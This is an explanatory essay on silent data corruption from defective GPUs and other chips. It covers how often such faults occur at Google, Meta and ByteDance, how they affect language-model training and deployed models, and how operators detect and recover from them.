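Large companies run so many chips that some are always producing errors. Nobody chooses which values a defective chip gets wrong, so these accidents are a natural test of blind corruption. The relevant cases involve silent data corruption, in which a hardware error produces a wrong value without the system reporting it.

Accidental faults in deployed systems are a rough test, because most known cases are errors in calculation, not flips in stored weights. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models. They ruled out memory as the source because error-correcting code (ECC) protected it. When a model is in use, a miscalculation affects one result, whereas a flipped weight affects every input until somebody reloads the model.

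Accidental faults also often produce errors unlike a single flipped bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a large simulation of faults in a GPU's logic gates, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that later additions to a running sum can mask a fault, so the final error is often far smaller than the flipped bit would suggest.

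A defective chip also tends to repeat its errors, so a hundred errors from one chip aren't a hundred independent trials. And accidental faults differ from blind attacks because an attacker who misses can try again by hammering other rows.

### How common faulty chips are

In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips cause silent corruption. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and they call these figures a lower bound because tests miss some faults. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate, about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of random bit flips from causes such as radiation. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* gives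 a second-hand figure of 361 defective parts per million for Alibaba. Facebook, now Meta, had already reported hundreds of faulty processors in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021).

Defective chips rarely give wrong outputs. In Google's checks, the median defective machine-learning chip gave 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days.

Large training runs encounter errors more often, however, because they use thousands of chips at once. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. For a later generation of models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected corruption, and that 6% of those repeats revealed genuine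 corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps.

Google's rates allow a rough check on Meta's count. At a rate of one faulty chip in a thousand, Meta would have 16 faulty GPUs, which would produce about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days, three times the number of interruptions Meta counted. The estimate is crude because it relies on a median and assumes that the two companies' chips are alike, but the difference would make sense if some errors never stopped the job.

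### How operators find them

Testing before use catches only a small share of defective chips. On one Google server platform, tests after installation but before any real work found 12% of the machines with defective chips. Tests on machines already in service found another 29%, and monitoring for suspicious events, such as unexplained crashes, found 49%. Checks built into important software found the last 10%. Confirming a defect is also hard. Google sent selected chips back to their manufacturers, who couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of cases.

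ByteDance found a quarter of its faulty GPUs before deployment and 40% around a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, whereas Mitra and colleagues mostly blame manufacturing defects that the factory missed or that surface early in a chip's life. Under either explanation, a chip that passes its first tests can start to fail later.

At ByteDance, two common stress-testing tools caught only 30% and 20% of the confirmed faulty GPUs. Many of these GPUs fail only on particular operations and particular numbers. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact computations that had triggered the alert, some GPUs went wrong every time and others about once in 100 million replays. Their own tool, SDCHunter, relies on such replays and caught 100%. But the percentages seem to be shares of the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had itself identified, so they can't include a faulty chip that every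 method missed.

### Training on hardware known to be faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same language model on both. Their software ensured that any two healthy servers would produce identical results down to the last bit, so every difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

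They first measured errors in individual calculations. After each part of each layer, they overwrote the faulty server's results with the healthy one's so errors couldn't build up. Three servers made no errors in this test. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values that the attention layers computed in the forward pass were wrong, but on 13 of the 15 servers, fewer than one in 60,000 were. A few of the wrong values were far off. On one server, the average relative error among the wrong values in one part of a calculation reached about 10^13.

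The effect on a whole training step was much smaller. Ma and colleagues compared the gradients, which determine how the software adjusts each weight, and found that the difference never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's total size.

Ma and colleagues then left the errors uncorrected for 2,500 steps of training from scratch. The loss stayed nearly identical to that on the healthy server, although the weights slowly drifted away from the healthy server's weights. On most servers they drifted at similar speeds, however often hardware errors occurred. The researchers infer that an error mainly nudges training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

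To see the effect on a finished model, the researchers trained the language model Mistral-7B further on six question-answering tasks on each faulty server, for a total of 90 runs. In 28 runs, the model gave the same test answers as the model trained on healthy hardware. In another 60, some answers changed, but accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower and often higher. Reordering the training data on healthy hardware changed about as many answers.

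The other two runs, both on the same server, ended with zero accuracy. In one of them, the loss jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover. Similar jumps earlier in training on other servers did no lasting harm.

Two ruined models out of 90 isn't a failure rate for ordinary training, because each run used only a server already known to be faulty. In a large run, a single bad server supplies only a small part of the gradient. But real runs last far longer than 2,500 steps, and Ma and colleagues think that longer training or a larger model might have produced loss jumps in the first experiment too.

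### Which bits matter during training

Researchers can't choose the errors that a defective chip makes, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected their own. They trained a language model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps on one healthy GPU. In about a tenth of the steps, they flipped a bit in the BF16 numbers going into some of the matrix multiplications and restored it right after. Each run flipped bits in only one position.

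Flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaN, and flips in the next two raised the final loss. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits made no noticeable difference. This is close to the pattern for flips in stored floating-point weights, although here the flips affected only temporary calculations.

Training has a safeguard that a stored weight lacks. If the total size of the gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a limit τ, the software shrinks the whole gradient:

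g → (τ / ‖g‖) × g

Gradient clipping scales an oversized gradient down to a threshold size τ, however large corruption has made it. If the gradient's size is infinite, the scaling factor is zero and the step contributes no new gradient. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient stalled training entirely. No similar limit applies to weights, so a weight that a bit flip changes to 10^37 stays at that value.

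The damage depends heavily on how often faults occur. Without faults, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. It was also 4.30 with faults in one step in a thousand, but it rose to 4.33 with faults in every hundredth step, 4.77 in every tenth and 7.38 in every step. Google confirmed corruption at a lower rate still, one step in 6,700, though the faults and the models are too different for a close comparison.

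### Is there a documented victim?

There seems to be no public record of random faults or a Rowhammer attack ruining a deployed model. The published Rowhammer attacks on models are researchers' demonstrations. Meta warns that one faulty device can give thousands of users wrong results, but it doesn't describe any model that failed this way.

The closest cases to faults in deployed systems come from training. ByteDance engineers saw the loss jump during one run and reran it from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The loss jumped in six of ten runs, and not always at the same step, which a software bug would be unlikely to cause. The engineers stopped training and traced the problem to a defective GPU. The model was still in development, so no user received its answers.

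The lack of a documented victim is only weak evidence of safety, because operators mostly learn of faults that are easy to notice. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs, 13 of which were discovered because a training job crashed or visibly misbehaved. Watching the loss and the gradients would have caught only a quarter of the 40 confirmed cases. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10%, and the loss at first moved by less than 5%. An engineer's notes, *Silent data corruption*, point out that Google doesn't say exactly how it detected the events in its Gemini training, or whether it caught only errors in high-order bits.

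*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* goes further and concludes that the most damaging corruption is the kind that nobody counts, but undercounting alone doesn't show this. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the hidden errors mostly left accuracy unchanged, while any test would have exposed the two ruined models. *TrainSDC* (2026) offers some support for the worry. It reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. An alarm that responds only to sudden jumps could miss some of the errors that do lasting damage.

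A successful blind attack on a floating-point model should be easier to notice, since a flip in a top exponent bit often destroys the model. But an operator whose model started producing nonsense would probably reload it, which would erase the evidence. Unless someone first compared the damaged weights with a clean copy, the incident would look like a software bug. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks hunting for bugs before they suspected the hardware.

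### How long the damage lasts

The weights of a model in use never change, so an operator can protect them with a checksum, a short number computed from all the weights. Any single bit flip changes the checksum, even if the flip is harmless. If the operator recomputes the checksum every hour and reloads the model after a mismatch, a flipped bit remains for half an hour on average.

An accuracy check measures the harm directly but can miss a small loss. On 1,000 new questions, the score of a model that is 80% accurate can easily vary by 2.5 points by chance. That would hide the average loss of 1.6 points that Huang and colleagues found after one random flip in a weight. Comparing individual answers to the same questions each time is more sensitive, provided the software gives identical answers when nothing is wrong.

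A checksum on the weights can't detect a chip that miscalculates, because the weights themselves are correct. Reloading them doesn't help, so the operator has to find the chip and remove it. To detect such errors while the system is running, Meta describes recording the normal range of each neuron's output and looking for values outside it, which adds enough overhead that operators would check only a sample of requests. Reloading does remove a bit flip caused by Rowhammer, but it may also give the attacker another chance to cause one.

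Training is harder to protect because the correct weights change at every step. Comparing checksums of the model's copies on different servers isn't enough. The servers combine their gradients, so one bad gradient changes every copy in the same way and the checksums still match.

Repeating the calculation works better. Altenbernd and colleagues had their software repeat a training step whenever the size of the weight updates changed abruptly. In 10,000-step runs on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, each undetected fault set training back by about 30–40 steps. With the repeats, the final loss was the same as without faults, and the monitoring added about 1% to the running time. However, they switched the fault off during each repeat, whereas a defective chip might make the same mistake again.

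If nobody notices the error at once, the saved checkpoints may be corrupted too. Zheng and colleagues estimated how the cost grows when a faulty GPU seldom produces a visible error. The last column assumes an older method of diagnosis that repeats the training job until the error returns:

| Chance of a visible error per step | Steps until one appears | Corrupted checkpoints | Cost of diagnosis, as a share of the full training run |
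|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.029% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 1 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 or more | 29% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 10 or more | 290% |

In the last row, finding one bad GPU costs almost as much as training three models. SDCHunter avoids most of this cost by splitting the cluster in half, giving both halves the same data and comparing checksums of the values passed between groups of layers. The halves replay fewer than 100 steps, and the comparison shows which group of machines to remove. Training then resumes within an hour from the last known good checkpoint, while engineers look for the defective GPU separately.
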